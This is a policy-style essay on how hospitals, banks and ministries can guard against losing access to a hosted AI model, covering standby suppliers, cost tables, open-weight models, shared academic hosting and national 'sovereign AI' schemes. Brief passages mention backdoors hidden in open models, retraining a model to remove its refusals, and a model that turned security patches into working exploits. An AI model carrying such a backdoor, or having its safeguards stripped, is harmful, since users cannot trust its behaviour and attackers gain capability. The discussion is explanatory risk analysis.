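The EU has one law aimed at foreign orders of this kind, the 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain listed American measures, chiefly on Cuba and Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank after the United States restored sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may not drop a customer to obey the listed sanctions without the Commission's permission. If the evidence suggests that it did so, the company has to prove it had another reason. But the court also accepted that forcing a company to keep a customer could be disproportionate if the company faced heavy losses in America. The statute could give a sanctioned customer some protection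 against being dropped by a European supplier, if the EU has listed the sanctions. It would do little to stop Anthropic from withdrawing, because Anthropic has to obey the US government whatever the EU decides.

Only the government that gives such an order can reliably lengthen the notice. The United States already does this with some sanctions. When the Treasury blacklisted the Russian aluminium company Rusal in April 2018, it gave businesses time to wind down their dealings, and it repeatedly extended the deadline until it lifted the sanctions in January 2019. Congress could require a similar period before an export order cuts off foreign hospitals from a hosted model they already use. Congress would surely want an exception for emergencies, though, and the June order would probably have qualified, because officials believed attackers could already misuse the model.

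## Second suppliers, open-weight models and publicly run AI

A provider's government can override any contract, so an institution may need another model ready to use as soon as it loses access to its current one. The cheapest way to prepare is to keep a second supplier on standby. Running an open-weight model usually costs more, although several institutions can share the machines. A national AI programme costs far more than either.

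### Choosing a substitute

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (July 2026), by Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, proposes that banks identify a substitute for each AI model before they need one. The method uses only published test results, so a bank can apply it before it has a contract with any of the suppliers.

The method takes scores for 288 models on 452 public tests and groups the tests by the kind of work they measure, such as analysing data or checking compliance with standards. Within each group it compares models in pairs, as chess ratings do, and a model gains points when it outscores another on the same test. A test counts for more if the best models still score differently on it and many recent models have scores for it. The method then rescales the ratings so that the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, which puts a model rated 60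 in roughly the top sixth. The bank averages these ratings for each area of its business, such as payments or regulation.

The substitute is the highest-rated model from a different provider, and the gap between the two ratings measures how much performance would drop in a failover, which means moving work to a standby when the main service fails. If a bank's model scores 68 in regulatory work and the best rival scores 66, the bank can probably switch and carry on. If the rival scores 58, the bank may prefer to have staff do the work by hand until the main model returns. The ratings can also show that only one provider's models are good enough for a task, in which case the bank has no substitute to prepare.

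A rating gap is only a rough guide, though. Established models' ratings typically change by less than 2 points when the data are updated, so a gap that small may mean nothing. A model also gets the same credit for winning a test by 0.1 percentage points as by 20. Few public tests cover compliance and financial crime, so the ratings are weakest in work that matters a great deal to bank regulators. Hudson presents the method as a way to draw up a shortlist and says any fallback needs its own operational, security, legal and risk review.

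A substitute supplier that the bank has planned for but not yet reviewed could take months to bring into service. During the emergency, the bank would have to vet the supplier, agree how it handles data and set up access before sending it any real documents. The bank would then have to adapt its prompts and test the answers.

A standby that has passed all these steps still needs upkeep to stay ready. Its provider may retire the standby model too, perhaps with 60 days' notice, which the institution may miss if nobody uses the model. The best check is regular use. If an institution sends 5% of its ordinary requests to the second model, faults will show up in a normal week and staff will learn how that model behaves. The contract should also reserve enough capacity for the other 95%, since a small account may hit its usage limit within minutes of a failover. An abstraction layer makes rerouting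 easier, but the projects in Kim's study that had one were late almost as often as those without.

### What a standby is worth

The invented customer in the first section loses $1.5 million for each month without service and needs four months to switch. In this example, keeping a tested standby would cost it $300,000 a year: $150,000 for staff time, $90,000 for testing new versions and $60,000 for the second supplier's fees and security reviews. The standby would cut the switching time to three days, or a tenth of a month.

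| Event | Loss without a standby | Loss with a standby | Yearly chance at which the standby pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-day suspension, no notice | $0.94 million | $0.15 million | 38% |
| Permanent withdrawal, no notice | $6 million | $0.15 million | 5% |
| Permanent withdrawal, two months' notice | $3 million | None | 10% |
| Permanent withdrawal, four months' notice | None | None | Never |

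The last column divides the yearly cost by the loss avoided. A customer that worried only about short suspensions would do better to wait them out. But if the yearly chances of the first three events were 20%, 3% and 5%, the standby would avoid a combined average loss of about $480,000 a year, well above its cost. These chances are guesses, and a real institution would have to guess too, because sudden withdrawals have been too rare to give reliable frequencies.

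The largest benefit of a standby may be a stronger bargaining position, which the budget leaves out. If the provider could withdraw its model without notice, a customer with no standby would accept any demand that cost it less than $9 million. With a standby, that ceiling would fall to $1.35 million, assuming that switching still cost $200,000 and the lasting loss from the weaker model stayed at $1 million. The customer would benefit every year, even if the provider never withdrew anything.

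A county clinic that would lose $15,000 a month cannot justify a $300,000 standby, but it could reasonably ask its records vendor to keep one for all of the vendor's customers to share.

### When both suppliers fail together

A standby is useful only if it keeps working when the main model stops. If half of the events in the budget stopped the standby too, the avoided loss would fall to about $240,000 a year and, on these figures, the standby would cost more than it saved.

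The same reasoning applies to ordinary outages. If two services each fail on 1% of days and their failures are unrelated, both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If half of each service's failures come from a shared cloud, both fail on the same day nearly twice a year.

| What the suppliers share | Event that can stop both | Substitute that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company | An outage, or closure of the customer's account | A model on another cloud or on the customer's own machines |
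| A country | An export order or sanctions | A supplier elsewhere, or weights the customer already holds |
| An underlying model | Retirement of the model, or a fault in it | A product built on a different model |

An institution that buys two companies' models through Amazon's Bedrock still depends on one Amazon account. A hospital may think its records system and dictation tool come from separate suppliers when both run on the same OpenAI model, and it will not find out unless it asks the vendors. Open-weight models can also share an origin, so two products with different names may have the same hidden fault. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

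The most independent backup is often the hardest to use, because a foreign supplier may offer a weaker model or fail a security review. The right choice depends on the risk. A hospital in Ohio worried about model retirements and outages can use a second American provider on a different cloud. A Danish ministry worried about an American export order would gain little from that and would do better with a model it can run without an American company's cooperation.

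### What downloaded weights protect against

An institution that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them as long as it has machines to run them. The developer cannot retire that copy, cut off its user or put a new safety classifier in front of it. The licence still matters, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists some open-weight releases as allowing only restricted use. But tighter terms on a later release do not normally apply to a copy already in use. Under the first section's formula, there need be no gap in service, because the institution chooses its own notice period.

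An organisation that runs an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing legitimate requests, which would have helped the CDC. The organisation then becomes responsible for preventing dangerous uses, and would have to build any filters it wanted.

Institutions can rent open-weight models by the request from many cloud companies, as they would a closed model, without owning the machines. If one host drops a customer, another can supply the same weights. Earlier tests should still mostly apply, and the customer needs only a short check that the new host's settings have not changed the answers. Moving between closed models requires a full new test. Renting the same open model from an American host and a European one may therefore be the best value of these arrangements, provided the model is good enough for the work.

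A large part of the technology industry endorsed open weights in the summer of 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces an open letter of 24 July, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter argues that open weights let customers avoid being "locked into a single provider" and keep the knowledge they build up. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It concedes that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

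According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open models after what happened to Fable 5. Many signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that customers need to run such models. This commercial interest may help explain why the letter includes so little about what running a model involves, but it does not make the argument about lock-in wrong.

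### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, depending on the task. Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability at four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177, so on this comparison an institution that ruled out Chinese models would be nearly three months further behind.

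In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the leading open model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. A delay of six to seven months matters to an agency defending its networks against attackers who may have a newer model, but much less to a hospital that spends six months testing each model and then keeps it for a year. Price may also favour open models. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price.

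These figures describe the largest open models, which few institutions can run themselves. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte per parameter, it would fill 2,800 gigabytes, so it would need 20 of the 141-gigabyte chips described in the previous section just to load. A hospital with one or two chips has to choose a much smaller model and accept a longer lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year.

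### Dead ends and Chinese developers

An organisation that downloads an open model has no guarantee that the developer will release another. *Project Greenhouse*, published in October 2026, warns that an organisation building on another developer's open models could reach a "dead end" if the releases stop or no longer suit it. It can keep its copy and train it further on its own examples, but without the original data and training recipe, it cannot rebuild the model with a different mix of data or a different design.

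Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, as Xu and colleagues note. But Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights.

An institution is in much less danger when a developer stops releasing open models than when a provider cuts off its access. An institution that relied on Llama lost nothing on the day Muse Spark appeared, and it could spend a year moving to another company's open model. Its copy would slowly fall behind, so the lasting loss D in the formula would grow each year, but the gap in service would stay at zero. The risk becomes serious only if most developers of open models stop releasing them at about the same time.

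A government could ban open-weight models. US policymakers debated doing so in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. The safety case for limits has since become stronger. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Nobody can withdraw that model now, which alarms security officials even though the same permanence makes open weights attractive to hospitals.

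Beijing could also restrict the supply of open-weight models. China has required licences for exports of some recommendation algorithms since 2020, and in October 2026 it drafted further export controls on AI. If such controls ever covered new open-weight models, a European ministry could keep the Kimi model it had already downloaded but might need a Chinese official's approval to get the next one. A ministry that used a Chinese company's hosted service would be more exposed, because Beijing could cut off its access to the model it was already using.

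Chinese open-weight models raise other concerns. *Project Greenhouse* gives the example of a model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. It also warns of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger even when the model runs on an isolated machine. Further training may correct the faults that testers find, but others may remain undetected. Distorted Chinese history matters a great deal in a model used in a school, but very little in one that summarises blood tests. A backdoor would be a greater worry in a model that writes software for a ministry.

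The project's own remedy is to train models from scratch on public data and publish every step. Its first result is a reranker, a small model that sorts search results by relevance, and the researchers did most of the work on a few chips. They accept that they cannot compete with the leading laboratories in general ability. Their approach suits an institution that wants full control of one narrow component, but it would not replace the model that drafts a hospital's letters.

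### What it takes to run a model

Dutch universities have some practical experience of running open models for their own staff. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, November 2026) is not a representative survey, but it reports what practitioners said about this at a workshop in Delft in March, which had more than 80 participants.

An AI service can run on modest equipment. Nebula, a service at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, runs on two graphics chips and has handled up to about 35 users at once. Delft University of Technology runs several open models on one server with three chips. Blablador, a larger German service, began on consumer graphics cards and now also uses supercomputers and cloud machines.

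Staff are harder to scale. Blablador started largely as one person's work, grew to a team of four and was hiring more. Someone has to choose models, update the software, watch for faults and help users. Some expensive chips failed often, while consumer cards were surprisingly stable. Automated agents also caused surges that could far exceed ordinary use, so the team had to limit how fast users could send requests.

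A university that moved all its AI work to a small local service in an emergency would probably overwhelm it. One institution at the workshop counted about 3.5 million requests a month from its network to commercial AI services, an average of roughly 80 a minute. A small local service is a realistic backup for the most important tasks if the institution has decided beforehand which those are.

Local hosting can also cost more than a commercial service. Suppose a server costs €150,000 a year, including its share of staff and electricity, and a provider charges €3 per million tokens. The server is cheaper only if the institution uses more than 50 billion tokens a year. Ahmed and colleagues report a concern that high Dutch electricity prices could favour commercial access when use is light or irregular. A machine kept only for emergencies gets the least use, so it makes sense to give it everyday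 work that is not urgent.

Institutions can spread these costs by sharing a host. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, is testing AI Hub, a national service that runs open models in SURF's own data centre. Users still partly depend on the host, because it decides which models to offer and when to drop them. But SURF's users own the cooperative and can take part in those decisions, which comes much closer to Pettit's standard than a provider's terms of service do.

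Several participants thought a model "six months behind" was acceptable for many academic purposes if it was reliable, cheaper or easier to govern. Researchers also have reason to prefer a model they control, because if a provider retires a model mid-project, they may have to repeat their experiments. Shared services of this kind may also suit a group of hospitals, but an emergency department would need a service that runs around the clock, and not all the Dutch services come with that guarantee.

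### National programmes and "sovereign AI"

Governments have gone further and paid for national models. A Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. South Korea chose five teams to build models with state funding and computing power, and India picked the company Sarvam AI to develop the country's first. Such efforts to bring AI under a country's own control are usually called "sovereign AI", and large American companies now sell products under the same label.

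In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (July 2026), Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues surveyed AI sovereignty products for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They counted 25 countries where Nvidia had helped set up AI data centres and 18 national initiatives with OpenAI. They concluded that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them. Even the smaller national firms in the survey relied on foreign chips, clouds or models. The institute has received money from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and one of the researchers advises Google, but the report's criticism does not serve these funders' interests.

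If Washington ordered suppliers to stop supplying these products, the effects would vary greatly by product. The last column below is an estimate of those effects, based on who controls the machines and the software.

| Product | Who runs it | Likely effect of an American cut-off order |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud with local data controls | The American company | Service stops unless a court intervenes |
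| American cloud software run by a local company | A local operator, such as S3NS or Bleu in France | Service continues for a time without updates |
| Disconnected system | Local staff in a secure building | Service continues without updates |
| OpenAI's models in a local data centre | OpenAI and its local partners | Service probably stops, because OpenAI controls the models |

Many of these products address risks other than a cut-off. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their own encryption keys so it cannot read their data. This protects a ministry's secrets from a foreign court but does not keep the service running. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. That promise has some value, but a court could hardly have ruled within the ninety minutes that Anthropic reportedly had to comply with an order in June 2026.

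Defenders of the American offers reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Quartz argues that Amazon and Microsoft can supply computing capacity faster and more cheaply than a government that builds from nothing, partly because they buy enough chips to bargain with Nvidia. OpenAI maintains that most countries cannot build an independent frontier model and should aim instead for access adapted to their needs. A June workshop described in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* likewise found that governments mainly want to manage their dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues largely accept this point and credit the programmes with giving some local developers their first real access to advanced chips.

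The reply is persuasive about cost, and right that a country can depend on American suppliers without giving them much power over its daily work. A chip is like the musket in the Great Lakes trade, because it keeps working after the seller stops selling. An export ban on chips would stop a country from expanding and eventually leave it with worn-out machines, but its hospitals would not lose AI immediately. A hosted model is more like the powder, because its users depend on continued supply. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for Nvidia's data centres, where a country can run open weights on machines it owns, than for a local version of ChatGPT.

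A government that mainly wants to protect its hospitals from a sudden cut-off could buy a reserve of chips and keep a tested open-weight model on them, without having to train a frontier model. Universities could use the spare capacity until an emergency. At Nebula's ratio of two chips to 35 people, about 200 chips would serve 3,500 hospital staff at once. The model would be fairly small, and running agents or processing long records would take more machines. But the reserve would cover the most urgent work while the hospitals looked for a permanent replacement.
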